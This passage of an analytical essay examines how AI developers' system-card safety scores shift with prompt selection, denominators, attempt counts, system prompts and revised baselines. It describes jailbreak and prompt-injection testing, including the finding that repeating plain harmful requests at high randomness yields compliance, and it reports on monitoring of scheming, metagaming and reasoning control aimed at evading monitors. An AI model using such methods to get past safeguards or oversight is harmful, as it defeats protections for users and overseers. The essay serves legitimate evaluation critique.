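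A developer can avoid the bias by choosing prompts without looking at any model's answers, or by collecting failures from both models. In the first example, the combined failures of A and B make a test of about 190 prompts, and each model passes 90 of them. The bias also fades as a test ages, because the test can fairly compare two models that both arrived after the developer chose the prompts. OpenAI introduced Production Benchmarks before releasing GPT-5, and newer models have not always scored higher on it. In the November addendum, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored below GPT-5's reasoning model in ten of thirteen categories.

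OpenAI discloses in the GPT-6 Astra card that its fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from attacker models told to defeat past GPT models, and that the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected. Half of the prompts came from a held-out attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which is a good check on whether Astra learned to resist only the attackers it met in training. The older models are still at a disadvantage, because by OpenAI's description the held-out attacker was aimed at them too.

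In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. If those tests used the fixed prompts, the choice of prompts accounts for some of the 32.5-point gap, and outsiders cannot tell how much.

The multi-turn test provides better evidence. The attacker starts fresh with each model, so Sol has no initial disadvantage, and OpenAI kept these attackers out of training. Astra still did better than earlier models, so its improvement is probably real, even if the fixed prompts exaggerate it.

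A developer can introduce the same bias by adjusting a test until some model fails it. OpenAI repeatedly revised a test in which an agent comes across a message board containing improper instructions. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none. OpenAI doesn't say which model it used while revising the test. If it was Sol, the comparison favoured Astra.

### When a test should go

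A saturated test takes effort to run and can give false reassurance. OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-5.4 card that its prompt-injection tests came from the same data as its training attacks, so a high score showed little about resistance to new ones. Sol scored perfectly on Connectors, but on a separate set of 1,810 attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, OpenAI reports that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded against Sol in an estimated 27.0% of scenarios. Astra's figure was 8.5%. OpenAI was right to stop presenting Connectors as evidence of safety. Replacing an easy test with a harder one tends to lower a developer's published scores, as the move to Production Benchmarks did.

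A saturated test can still reveal that a later model has got worse. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored 1.000 on extremism. If OpenAI had retired that category as saturated, nobody outside the company would have seen GPT-5.5's 0.925. A single perfect score is also weak evidence of saturation when the test is small. The extremism scores in OpenAI's recent tables are all consistent with a set of 53 conversations, on which 0.925 would mean four failures. A model that fails 5% of such conversations would still get a perfect score on a set of 53 about one time in fifteen.

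Keeping an old test in the results table can take little effort. OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is close to the point where only noise separates leading models, and it recommends HealthBench Professional instead. It still reported Astra's results on every version.

OpenAI's best-documented retirement of a test was outside safety testing, and involved SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that measures whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark), mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every other problem would score roughly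 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI also showed that models had seen some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced original fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions for some tasks. OpenAI then stopped reporting the benchmark, published examples that others could check, and recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor.

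Even this careful audit looked only at problems that a model often failed, so it could find tests that rejected good answers but was unlikely to find tests that accepted bad ones. The successor, SWE-bench Pro, turned out to have both faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, including some whose tests let incomplete fixes pass, and withdrew the company's recommendation of the benchmark. A developer that had discarded its old benchmark because of the first notice would have replaced one flawed measure with another.

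### What a fair retirement notice would contain

A fair notice would give the new model's and its predecessor's scores on the old test, with the number of items. OpenAI did most of this for the Standard evaluation by printing both models' scores, but not for Search and Function-Calling. The new model's score on the old test matters most when the replacement test is built from the old model's failures, because a bridge run on the new test is then biased.

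The notice would also include evidence suited to the stated reason. For saturation, this is the number of failures among recent models, including the smaller and faster ones; for a faulty grader, a check of both passing and failing responses; and for overlap, the share of items that the two tests have in common. The developer should also say whether it decided to drop the test before or after seeing the new model's result. Dropping a test after a bad result can be correct, but readers may then reasonably ask for stronger evidence.

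If another test now covers the same harm, the developer would name that test in the notice and explain how it chose the test's items, including which models' failures it drew on. After merging tests, the developer would publish each part's score and size for at least one more release.

Finally, the notice would state what would bring the test back. OpenAI did this for Anti-Scheming and Memory, which it said it would leave out only until it had better versions. For a saturated test, the developer could keep a frozen copy, run it privately on each new model, and commit to publishing the result if the score fell below a stated level. With such a commitment for extremism, OpenAI could have dropped the row after three perfect scores, and readers would still have learned about GPT-5.5's four failures.

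## Changing the denominator or the test conditions

A developer can change a model's score on a test without changing the prompts or grader, either by using a different denominator or by running the model under different conditions.

### Claims or responses

OpenAI tests factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged an earlier model's mistakes. In April 2026, it reported that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI said this was because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response.

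Taken literally, the 23% would mean that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, because a higher figure would put GPT-5.5 above 100%. OpenAI more probably means that the share of false claims fell by 23%, and the following arithmetic assumes so. Let *q* be the chance that a claim is false and *k* the number of claims in a response. If errors are independent:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

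Here are some invented but realistic numbers:

| | False claims | Claims per response | Responses with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2.00% | 20 | 33.2% |
| Newer model | 1.54% | 25 | 32.2% |
| Newer model, if it made no extra claims | 1.54% | 20 | 26.7% |

If each response makes five extra claims, a 23% drop in the error rate per claim reduces the share of responses containing an error by only 3%. Without the extra claims, that share would have fallen by 20%. The formula overstates the share because real errors tend to cluster, since one false premise can lead to several false claims. Even so, making more claims increases the share of responses containing an error.

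The claim error rate is useful to someone looking up a single fact, but someone acting on a whole answer needs the response error rate, which is the share of responses containing any false claim. A developer could lower the claim error rate by padding answers with obvious truths. If the older model added 20 safe statements to each response, its claim error rate would halve to 1%, but readers would receive just as many false statements. Shortening answers would lower the response error rate. Publishing both rates with the average number of claims per response would expose either tactic.

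OpenAI has changed which pair of rates it reports. In April and August it reported the claim rate and the response rate, but in July and September it replaced the claim rate with the rate at which a model repeated the specific error a user had flagged. Leaving out the claim rate in July didn't obviously favour the company, since that rate had shown the larger gain in April. But readers can't follow the claim rate from GPT-5.5 to Astra.

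### Messages, conversations or users

The same arithmetic applies to long conversations. OpenAI counts each message separately in its simulated mental-health conversations. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic instead reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, so one bad reply fails the whole conversation.

On simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI gave the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol a per-message score of 0.901, down from 0.967 for the model it replaced in ChatGPT. If each conversation contained ten replies and failures were independent, Sol would get through 35% of conversations without a failure, compared with 71% for the older model. The drop would then be 36 points when measured per conversation, rather than 6.6 points per message.

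Failures probably aren't independent, because a model that has misread a situation may go on misreading it. The message score is a poor guide to the conversation score, since the same number of failures would leave 90% of Sol's conversations free of failures if they were packed into as few conversations as possible, but only 1% if they were spread as widely as possible.

The denominator affects comparisons between companies. Sonnet 5's 63% on Anthropic's multi-turn self-harm test looks far worse than Sol's 90.1% partly because it counts conversations rather than messages. If each conversation had ten independent replies, 63% of conversations would correspond to about 95.5% of messages. The companies also use different conversations and rubrics, so this doesn't show that Sonnet 5 is safer.

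Conversation length affects the message score and the conversation score differently. If a simulated user chats harmlessly for five more turns before raising a dangerous subject, the extra replies will mostly pass and raise the message score, but they can only lower the conversation score or leave it unchanged.

Counting users gives yet another figure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These rates describe users rather than failures by the model, but a developer could count failures in the same ways. Counting users over a month instead of a week would probably raise the percentage further.

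### Hard prompts or ordinary traffic

GPT-5.5 failed on 17.8% of OpenAI's hard harassment prompts, compared with an estimated 0.056% of turns in ordinary traffic. OpenAI made that estimate by taking de-identified conversations with GPT-5.4, replacing the final reply with one from GPT-5.5, and having a program label the results.

A thousand hard prompts would produce about 178 failures, whereas finding that many in ordinary traffic would take about 318,000 turns. Hard prompts also cover dangerous situations that rarely arise. OpenAI adds that small differences in measurement can considerably change the reported rate of a very rare event. Hard prompts are therefore useful for comparing models on known weaknesses.

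But hard prompts seem to predict poorly whether failures will become more or less common after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7, about as often as a coin toss would. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the researchers were testing their own method. But they work at OpenAI, so the poor result for hard prompts also reflects badly on a test their own company has relied on in its system cards.

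The simulation can also be badly wrong. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse a calculator tool in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live product.

"Ordinary traffic" also leaves out many conversations. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, enterprise customers, software developers' traffic and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI excluded conversations involving images or other media, and users who hadn't allowed it to use their data to improve models. If people take their most sensitive questions to Temporary Chats, the measured rate may be lower than the rate across all of ChatGPT.

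OpenAI has published its harassment estimates in three formats:

| Model | As published | Violations per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 99.9534% of outputs comply | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.056% of turns violate | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.6 turns in 100,000 violate | 8.6 |

Almost all of the apparent fall in harassment from GPT-5.5 to Sol came from the change in measurement. On a common scale, the figures fall 85%, from 56 to 8.6 per 100,000, but OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it called the older estimates not comparable. It also never checked its GPT-5.5 forecast against what happened. When it ran GPT-5.5 through the new simulation, in effect a bridge run, it found no significant change in harassment between the two models. That comparison was sensitive enough to detect a rise from about 50 to 70 per 100,000 in disallowed sexual content, so it should have detected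 a fall as large as 85%.

Results from hard tests and live use can also disagree. The fall in Sol's self-harm score in August was statistically significant, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the disparity. OpenAI gave no sample size for the live trial, which could easily have missed a real increase in rare failures, so the result is only weak reassurance.

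### One attempt or many

A model may resist an attack once and give in when the attacker tries again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% over 10 attempts, 63% over 100 and 98% over 392, the number of attempts in the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised.

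The attack with 392 tries used 49 different settings for how randomly the model chooses its words, with eight tries at each. Its reported success rate was 89%, compared with 31% for the competing attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues ran a new experiment to see whether the settings or the repetition had made the difference. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models, 49 times under each of the 49 settings. The success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random.

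Suppose, as an extreme example, that under one setting a model always complies with two requests out of ten and never with the other eight. A single attempt succeeds 20% of the time on average, and further attempts don't help. Under a more random setting, the model has a 20% chance of complying with each of the ten requests on each attempt. A single attempt still succeeds 20% of the time, but with 49 attempts per request, the model will almost certainly comply with all ten at least once.

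Repeating a plain request many times can work about as well as a much more elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a highly random setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Another study had reported a success rate of 31% for a single try at such requests and 88% for the best of its 17 attack methods. The studies' graders were not identical, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable.

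Anthropic publishes prompt injection success rates both per attempt and per scenario, and the two can move in opposite directions. In tests where Claude Sonnet 4.6 operated a computer with its reasoning mode on, adding safeguards cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 12.0% to 6.21%. But the number of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded rose from 6 to 9 out of 14. The rise may be due to chance, but a developer with these results could have reported either that the safeguards nearly halved the success rate or that they increased the number of vulnerable scenarios by half.

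Counting scenarios instead of attempts can also hide a large improvement. In coding tests with reasoning off, safeguards reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 from 45.26% to 8.70%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

Readers can't reliably convert between per-attempt and per-scenario success rates. In the same coding tests, with reasoning on and no safeguards, 0.31% of attempts against Sonnet 5 succeeded. If all 40 scenarios had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts at each would have produced at least one success in about 18 or 19 of them. The actual number was 7, so Sonnet 5's weaknesses were concentrated in a few scenarios.

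The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attacker. Anthropic describes its set-up as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact target and risk detection with each attempt. Reporting results at several attempt counts, as both companies do in some tests, avoids having to choose one. But the range can change too. Anthropic's older external benchmark goes up to 100 attempts and its replacement stops at 15, partly because the new test gives more information at low counts. Comparing the highest figure from each would make models look more resistant than comparing results at the same number of attempts.

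### System prompts and reasoning effort

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation begins. Anthropic tests its models without one, as software developers can use them through its programming interface (API), and with the prompt from its consumer service, claude.ai. The choice reverses the order of Sonnet 5 and its predecessor:

| Test and model | No system prompt | claude.ai |
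|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn self-harm, Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) |
| Multi-turn self-harm, Sonnet 5 | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Single harmful requests, Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% (±0.13) | 98.29% (±0.11) |
| Single harmful requests, Sonnet 5 | 96.65% (±0.15) | 99.20% (±0.07) |

The self-harm results are too imprecise to establish either ranking. If the margins are 95% intervals from independent samples, Sonnet 5's 11-point deficit has a margin of about 13 points, and its 8-point lead has a margin of 10. Anthropic says the deficit is not statistically significant. The evidence that the prompt helps Sonnet 5 is much stronger, since its score rises by 27 points with a margin of about 12.

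The reversal is clearer for single requests, where the gap is about one point in each direction, several times its margin of error. Anthropic traces Sonnet 5's lower score without a system prompt mainly to advice on reducing the harm of illegal drugs, which sometimes included specific doses. The claude.ai system prompt largely prevents this, but with it Sonnet 5 also refuses 1.54% of harmless requests, up from 0.59%.

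Both sets of scores are useful because people using claude.ai get the model with the prompt, while a company building its own product may not add comparable instructions. A developer that published only one set, or switched sets between cards, could make the same model look better or worse than its predecessor.

A change in test conditions can also make a developer's progress look smaller than it is. OpenAI's earlier tests of whether coding agents overwrite users' work included extra instructions to be careful. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI trained the models to work without those instructions, and Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites. If GPT-5.5's score still came from a run with the extra instructions, the comparison understated Sol's progress.

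Reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, raises similar problems. In August, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest effort available in the product because that covers most use. It ran its tests of dangerous capabilities at the highest effort to find the upper limit of those capabilities. Both choices are reasonable, but higher effort is sometimes the harder test of safety. OpenAI suspects that Sol exceeds its instructions more often than GPT-5.5 partly because Sol is more persistent at the highest efforts. In the Astra card, OpenAI therefore gives many of its results on disobeying restrictions at maximum effort.

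Anthropic has to compare models that always reason with models whose reasoning users can turn off. In its harmful-request tests, Anthropic averages the results with reasoning on and off where both exist, and otherwise uses the results with reasoning on. This rule is clear, but it can affect rankings. In a browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, which always reasons. Against Opus 4.8, they succeeded 31.5% of the time with reasoning and 17.8% without. Mythos 5 looks slightly more resistant when both models reason, but Opus 4.8 would look more resistant if Anthropic had averaged its two results (24.7%). Anthropic avoided this problem by listing the two results separately.

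### Excluded items

Some test items produce no usable result, perhaps because the model ran out of time or a tool failed. Suppose a model handles 80 of 100 tasks safely and 10 unsafely, and the other 10 runs crash. Its score is 80% if crashes count as failures, 88.9% if the developer leaves them out, and 90% if they count as safe because nothing harmful happened. A developer that changed this rule between models could raise its score by up to ten percentage points.

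Sometimes a developer has to leave a whole model out of a comparison. Anthropic revised its test of requests for help with tracking and surveillance, but it had already withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to a US export-control directive, so it didn't run them on the new version. It marked their results "n/a" instead of reusing scores from the old one, which lets readers see that the comparison is incomplete.

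OpenAI excluded one type of instruction from a test of whether models can control how they write their private reasoning, which might help them evade monitoring. It cited technical reasons and applied the exclusion to every result in the card, so those results are comparable with one another, but not necessarily with results in older cards. In March, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 controlled 0.3% of reasoning texts 10,000 characters long. In July, it reported 0.7% for the same model at about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 20,000 characters, even though longer texts are supposed to be harder to control. If the test had nine equally weighted types of instruction, removing one could raise the average by at most an eighth, far less than the reported rise. Something else must also have changed, unless one of the units is a misprint.

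### A change in the mix

An overall score can rise even when the model gets worse in every category. Suppose a test has two categories, and the developer changes how much each contributes to the total:

| | Old score | New score | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier category | 99 | 98 | 50% | 80% |
| Harder category | 81 | 80 | 50% | 20% |
| Total | 90 | 94.4 | | |

The total rises by 4.4 points although both categories fell by one. The change can be split into a rate effect, from the model's results within each category, and a mix effect, from the new weights:

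rate effect = 0.5 × (98 − 99) + 0.5 × (80 − 81) = −1

mix effect = (0.8 − 0.5) × 98 + (0.2 − 0.5) × 80 = +5.4

total change = −1 + 5.4 = +4.4

In this example, the rate effect is −1 with either the old or the new weights, because both categories fell by the same amount. If the harder category had fallen from 81 to 71 instead, the rate effect would be −5.5 with the old weights and −2.8 with the new. The mix effect would be +8.1 or +5.4, respectively, and the total would still rise by 2.6 points. A developer that reports the two effects separately should therefore say which weights it used.

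When a developer samples test conversations from ordinary traffic, the mix changes whenever users start asking about different things, even if nobody deliberately alters the test. Williams and colleagues isolated this effect by having GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its predecessor's time and from its own. The change in conversations would have thrown their forecasts off by a factor of about 2.5 at most, much less than the errors caused by the simulated environment. OpenAI can remove the effect when comparing two models in simulation by having both reply to the same conversations, as it did with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on its internal coding work.

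For a test with fixed categories, the developer only has to publish each category's score and weight. Readers can then apply the old weights to the new scores, much as epidemiologists adjust for age when they compare death rates in two countries. In this example, that gives 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 80 = 89, one point below the old total.

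## Following one model's score through successive system cards

Following one model through several system cards shows how far changes in measurement have moved published scores. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in November 2025, is a good choice because OpenAI kept it as a comparison in four later cards.

### GPT-5.1 Thinking in five cards

The scores below are from Production Benchmarks, OpenAI's set of difficult conversations. OpenAI published the November scores when it launched the model. The December scores come from its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, and the rest come from the system cards for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

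| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Nov 2025 | Dec 2025 | Mar 2026 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.860 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Violence ("gore" in the July card) | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.855 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Harassment | 0.747 | 0.749 | 0.706 | 0.706 | – |
| Hate | 0.839 | 0.824 | 0.841 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Sexual content | 0.895 | 0.927 | 0.934 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
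| Sexual content involving minors | 0.901 | 0.935 | 0.913 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

(The December card labels the wrongdoing row just "Illicit", but its score for GPT-5.1 Instant, a faster relative, is the same as November's score for non-violent wrongdoing.)

Many of these changes could be due to chance. GPT-5.1 Thinking's score on personal data, a category that only the first two cards include, fell from 1.000 to 0.931. OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations, but every personal-data score in those cards fits a set of 29, so the fall would amount to two extra failures. The harassment score's fall of about four points would exceed sampling error only if the test had at least about 900 conversations, and the sets whose size can be guessed from the rounded scores seem much smaller.

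Chance probably doesn't explain the changes in the top two rows. The score for non-violent wrongdoing rose by 15.3 points between March and April. Rounding suggests that the March set had at least 104 conversations, which would give the rise a margin of error of about 7 points. The violence score fell by 13 points between December and April. Scores in that category are consistent with a set of 129 conversations in the first two cards and 65 in the last two, which gives a margin of about 11 points. These margins treat the runs as independent samples, but two runs on the same prompts would normally differ by less.

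If those sizes are right, OpenAI changed the violence test substantially while keeping its name. In July, OpenAI explained that the policy behind the renamed category covers only graphic or gratuitous gore, not violent roleplay or help with violence. The April and July scores are identical, which suggests that the test didn't change when OpenAI renamed it, but OpenAI may already have narrowed it during the winter.

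### Gains that depend on the card

Revising an old model's score also revises the progress that its successors appear to have made. Here is the change from GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking, in points, calculated from each model's launch card and then from two cards that list both models:

| | Launch scores (Dec and Mar) | March card | April card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | +4.7 | +7.7 | +0.7 |
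| Violence | −12.2 | −7.8 | −4.6 |
| Harassment | −6.9 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Hate | +2.0 | −3.6 | +1.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | −0.4 | −2.5 | +1.8 |
| Self-harm | +2.4 | +3.4 | +2.6 |

In March, OpenAI described the gain on non-violent wrongdoing as statistically significant. Seven weeks later it raised GPT-5.2's score from 0.923 to 0.993, which left a gain of 0.7 percentage points, or about two conversations in 300. The April card doesn't mention that the revision undid one of the two improvements OpenAI had singled out.

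The March card suggests that comparing models only within one card, which is the usual advice, can also fail. Between March and April, OpenAI changed seven of the nine scores for each of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, while all nine for GPT-5.4 stayed the same to three decimal places. GPT-5.4's violence score, 0.831, fits a set of 65 conversations, as do all the April and July scores. The March scores for the two older models, 0.855 and 0.909, are impossible with 65 conversations but would fit 55. OpenAI may therefore have tested GPT-5.4 on a newer version of the test than the older models. This is an inference from rounding, and it would be wrong if, say, ten responses from each older model were missing. If it is right, the April table corrected the comparison and thereby removed most of a gain that OpenAI had claimed.

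The differences grow over a longer span. On violence, GPT-5.6 Sol's launch score of 0.708 is 22.2 points below GPT-5.1's launch score, but only 9.2 points below GPT-5.1's score in the July card. More than half of the apparent decline is therefore due to the change in GPT-5.1's score. The remaining 9.2 points are within the margin of error for 65 conversations.

Sometimes the choice of baseline score determines whether a model appears to have improved or declined. GPT-5.5 scored 0.959 on self-harm in April and 0.917 in July, so Sol's 0.945 is a small decline from the April score but a small improvement on the July score.

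### Why an old model's score moves

OpenAI's standard explanation is that comparison scores come from the latest versions of older models. Companies do update models after release, and updates can change scores greatly. In its November card, OpenAI listed two dated versions of GPT-5 Instant. On conversations with users who might be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania, the August version scored 0.251 and the October version 0.944. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883, which is 0.632 better than the August version and 0.061 worse than the October version. OpenAI described the result as a slight regression from October.

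OpenAI made a similar choice in August 2026, when it had three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant to compare with a new version of Sol. The three versions scored 0.604, 0.797 and 0.827 on gore, in order of release, and Sol scored 0.765. OpenAI compared Sol with the most recent version and reported that Sol did worse. Using the latest version is sensible because it is the model users are about to lose, and it was also the stricter comparison both times. However, a name such as "GPT-5.5 Instant" doesn't give readers a fixed baseline for measuring progress over several releases.

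The "latest versions" label can't explain everything. All 24 of July's scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 match April's, including the hate scores that OpenAI apparently carried over. GPT-5.5's scores changed in seven of eight rows.

In March, GPT-5.4 scored 62.6 on HealthBench, the medical test. In April, OpenAI said that it had updated its implementation of the test and recomputed older scores. GPT-5.4's score before any length adjustment was now 55.7, a drop too large to be due to chance on a test with 5,000 conversations, while GPT-5.1's score hardly changed. The average length of GPT-5.4's answers also fell, from 3,311 characters to 2,275. A new grader can't shorten a model's answers, so OpenAI must have changed the model, its settings or the way the test presents questions. GPT-5.5's unadjusted score of 58.4 is 4.2 points below GPT-5.4's launch score but 2.7 points above the recomputed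 score in the April card.

In other cases the grader was probably at fault. In November, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.936 on requests about self-harm that included images, down from 0.976 for GPT-5, and OpenAI said it was working on this regression. GPT-5.2 scored 0.941 in December. OpenAI examined the failures by hand, found that the grader had wrongly failed some acceptable responses, and promised to fix it. In the March card, GPT-5.1 Thinking's score rose to 0.987 and GPT-5.2's to 0.997. The card doesn't mention a fix to the grader, but the timing suggests one, and much of November's regression may not have been real. GPT-5.4's score is 5.8 percentage points above GPT-5.2's launch score but only 0.2 points above GPT-5.2's score in the March card.

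The December card also contains a possible reason for the unexplained fall in GPT-5's jailbreak score between August and November 2025. OpenAI disclosed that it had removed the prompts on which all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, were consistently safe. Two models have the same scores in November and December, so OpenAI had probably removed these prompts by November.

Removing prompts that every model passes multiplies each model's failure rate by the same factor. GPT-5's failure rate rose from at most 0.5% to 2.6%, so if the filter explains the whole change, OpenAI removed at least four fifths of the prompts. Such a filter preserves the models' ranking and makes differences between them easier to see. But it also makes earlier and later scores incomparable, and readers learned of it one system card after it took effect.

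In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic attributes changes in older models' scores to "routine evaluation updates". Anthropic doesn't say whether these updates changed the prompts, the grader or both, and it doesn't print the old scores beside the new ones. It gives margins of error, though, which OpenAI's main tables lack. Sonnet 4.6's margin on single harmful requests is 0.13 points, so chance would be unlikely to explain a change of even a quarter of a point in that score between cards.

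OpenAI's warnings have become more accurate. Up to April, it told readers that scores for older models "may vary slightly" from those at launch, which understates a 15-point change. In July, it added the broader warning against comparisons with older cards that it later repeated for Astra. But that warning covers every row equally, so readers can't tell which rows OpenAI rebuilt.

### Google's relative scores

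Google DeepMind avoids conflicting absolute scores by not publishing any for its automated content-safety tests. It reports only how far each model differs from an earlier one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) compares that model with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro compares it with Gemini 3.0 Pro:

| Change from the earlier model, in points | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
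|---|---|---|
| Safety, text | +0.10 | −1.35 |
| Safety, multiple languages | +0.11 | −5.45 |
| Safety, images | −0.33 | 0 |
| Tone of refusals | +0.02 | −3.31 |
| Unjustified refusals | −0.08 | +0.25 |

For tone, higher is better. For the other rows, the Gemini 3.6 Flash card says that lower is better.

This format allows a fair comparison between two models if Google runs both on its current tests, as the cards imply, because neither score then comes from an older test.

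But a difference gives little idea of how safe either model is. A fall of 1.35 points would eliminate about two thirds of violations if 3.5 Flash broke the text policies in 2% of test cases, but only about 7% of them if it did so in 20%. If the multilingual score is a violation rate, 3.5 Flash's must have been at least 5.45%, because the score fell by that many points and 3.6 Flash's can't be below zero.

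Readers also can't add the differences from successive cards to get a trend. Suppose a developer releases models A, B and C, and replaces its test after releasing B. These are the violation rates, including some that the developer wouldn't publish:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 10% |
| Model B | 3% | 12% |
| Model C | – | 11% |

B's card reports a change of −1 point from A, and C's card reports −1 point from B. Together they suggest an improvement of two points, but on the new test C is one point worse than A. The error in the sum is the difference between the two tests' measurements of the step from A to B:

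(B − A on the old test) − (B − A on the new test) = −1 − (+2) = −3

The sum is unreliable because the new test can change different models' scores by different amounts. Between December and April, GPT-5.1's violence score fell by 13 points and GPT-5.2's fell by 7.6. Random error also accumulates. If four differences have the same margin of error and their errors are independent, their sum has twice that margin.

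Google's warning against comparing results across cards has the same wording in the February and July cards, so readers can't tell from it whether anything changed between them. Even the baseline can be unclear. The table for Gemini 3.1 Pro compares it with 3.0 Pro, but a footnote about tone names Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because someone copied the footnote from an older card.

The summary above that table is also more favorable than the figures. Google DeepMind says Gemini 3.1 Pro outperforms its predecessor on both safety and tone. If lower is better for the safety scores, as in the later card, two of the three got slightly worse. Google labels both increases "non-egregious". It says it reviews flagged responses by hand, and that most of the losses were false alarms or not egregious. Reviewing flagged responses can't find violations that the automated grader missed.

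### What the change logs record

Developers also revise cards after publishing them. The GPT-6 Astra card opens with a change log, which had six dated entries within four weeks of launch. Each entry names the part of the card that changed, and most give a reason. In one entry, OpenAI noted that some alignment tests had new versions and that Astra's results on them were in an appendix.

The log is less useful for checking numbers. The entry on Astra's misconfigured HealthBench runs doesn't include the old scores or describe what was wrong with the set-up. Someone who hadn't saved the original page couldn't tell from the log whether the scores had gone up or down. A line with the old and new scores would have shown this.

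Another entry concerns what OpenAI calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored instead of only doing its task. OpenAI removed a plot comparing metrics in the metagaming section "to reduce confusion", and added examples of the reasoning that its monitor had flagged. In the same update, OpenAI explained that the tests detect only metagaming that a model writes down. The plot may well have been misleading, but removing it also removed results that readers could have checked against the new explanation. OpenAI could have moved the plot to an appendix with a warning.

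In April, OpenAI updated the GPT-5.4 card's section on monitoring, with a short notice that did not explain the change. A PDF of the March version survives, so readers can compare the two. In March, OpenAI reported that monitoring had improved substantially on a group of tests of misbehaviour by agents, to nearly 100%, and had become less reliable on impossible tasks. In the updated version, OpenAI reversed both conclusions, reporting a substantial decline on the agent tests and an improvement on the impossible tasks. The model and the publication date at the top of the card are the same in both versions.

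A change of method may be responsible. The updated text describes a filter that makes some of the estimates less sensitive to noise, and the March text doesn't mention one. The revision replaced a very good result with a bad one on tests that include sabotage and scheming, which a company interested only in appearances would have had little reason to do.

Anthropic also listed its corrections to the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card. Google says it may update its model cards, but the cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash give only their month of publication and have no change log.

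### Criticism, bad news and intent

In November 2025, Simon Willison complained about the lack of detail on Production Benchmarks. Without the number of conversations or a description of them, outsiders have to guess from the rounding of scores whether a test has changed. Willison also found that he had missed a separate PDF, published two weeks earlier, in which OpenAI defined two of the categories. A reader who wants to follow a score may therefore need several documents for each model.

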